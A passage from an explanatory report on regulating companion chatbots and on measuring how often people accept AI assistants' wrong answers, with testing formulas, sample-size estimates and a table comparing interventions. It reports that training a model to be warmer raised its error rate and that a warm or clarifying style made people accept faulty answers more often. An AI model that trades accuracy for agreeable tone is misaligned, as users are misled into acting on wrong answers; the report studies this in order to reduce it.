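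Other governments have written rules specifically for companion-like services. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to say that the chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was. They must also remind users they know are minors at least every three hours. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities. The draft required services to remind users that they are talking to an AI and to prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

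These rules may prevent deception, and the reminders may help people who are becoming too attached to a chatbot. But neither can help much with wrong answers, because the notice is the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Maria knows that ChatGPT is an AI, but not that it is wrong about Toronto. In the *Science* experiments, an AI label lowered people's trust in the adviser without making its advice less persuasive.

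A standing notice that "AI can make mistakes" has the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that vague suspicion does little to stop people from accepting faulty text. After the experiment, the researchers showed participants each fault and asked whether they had noticed it. Those who had noticed the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time, compared with 90% for those who had only suspected that something was wrong and 92% for those who had noticed nothing. People's memories of what they noticed may be unreliable, but the difference between 24% and 90% is very large.

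A law could instead require companies to tell users when a particular answer is likely to be wrong. That would be more useful but much harder to comply with, because models' hedges poorly reflect their confidence. A regulator could more easily require companies to measure and publish how often people accept their assistants' errors.

### Testing before release

Developers routinely test how often a model is wrong. To know how much harm its errors might do, they also need to know how often people accept them. If *e* is the share of answers that are wrong, *F* the share of wrong answers that people accept and *H* the share of right answers that they accept, then for every 100 answers:

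- accepted errors = 100 × *e* × *F*
- rejected right answers = 100 × (1 − *e*) × (1 − *H*)

Training a model to be warmer could raise *e*, as it did in the *Nature* study, and a warm tone could raise *F*. Testing only the model will miss the change in *F*, while showing people fixed answers in different tones will miss the change in *e*. A company should compare both totals for the old and new versions before release.

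Asking people whether they trust an assistant can miss changes in how often they accept its faulty answers. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, clarifying questions raised acceptance of faulty answers by 13 points but did not change people's general trust in the assistant. Companies also can't rely on people's accounts of their own habits. Of the 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI. Yet when an answer was faulty, participants pointed out the fault only 30% of the time after clarifying questions and 38% of the time without them.

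Choosing errors for a test takes care. In a pilot study, Zheng and colleagues gave 21 people one answer that broke a requirement and another that misreported a source. Six spotted the first error and only one spotted the second. If almost nobody can spot an error, a test can't show whether a new style makes people more likely to miss it. But a company that tests only obvious errors will learn little about the ones most likely to mislead its users. The model's own past mistakes would probably be the best source, since they have the same mix of obvious and subtle errors that users encounter.

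The test has to cover each major language. The experiments on medical hedges, sources and clarifying questions were all in English, so they don't show whether a German user checks less when an assistant says *du*. Changing the language can also affect both *e* and *F*. In formal Javanese, for example, a model might make more mistakes while sounding more competent. Averaging over languages could hide this, just as the average across six countries may have hidden opposite reactions in Brazil and Japan.

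Such tests need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the acceptance of wrong answers, a company would need people's responses to about 1,600 wrong answers in each style. If each person sees five wrong answers, that means more than 300 people per style and language. The company would need still more people because responses from the same person tend to be similar. A company with hundreds of millions of users can easily afford such a test, although it would be expensive for a university department.

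The company shouldn't plant errors in a live product, where someone might act on them. It could run the test with paid volunteers, including some who have used the assistant for months, and tell them the right answers afterwards.

### The options compared

In the table, "pp" gives the change in the share of answers that people accepted.

| Option | Evidence | Right answers | Wrong answers | Main gap |
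|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedge | Medical questions, 404 people | −3 pp | −8 pp | Models' hedges track their confidence poorly |
| Impersonal hedge | Same experiment | −12 pp | −15 pp | Same |
| Reliability figure or colour coding | Kellij and Kerstholt, 606 people | Not measured | Not measured | Told people little they didn't already assume |
| Explanation | Kim and colleagues, 308 people | +11 pp | +5 pp | Questions were unusually misleading |
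| Sources added to an explanation | Same experiment | +2 pp | −6 pp | Effect of bad or invented sources |
| Visible contradictions | Same experiment | Not measured | −14 pp | Only three wrong answers had them |
| Clarifying questions | Zheng and colleagues, 180 people | +15 pp | +13 pp | Whether listing requirements would help |
| Less human-like wording | Cheng and colleagues, 500 prompts | Not measured | Not measured | May remove useful hedges |
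| Training that matches tone to task | Shi and colleagues, three small models | Not tested on people | Not tested on people | Large models; messages that need two tones |
| Telling users it is an AI | *Science* experiment, 801 people | Not measured | Not measured | Advice was just as persuasive with the label |
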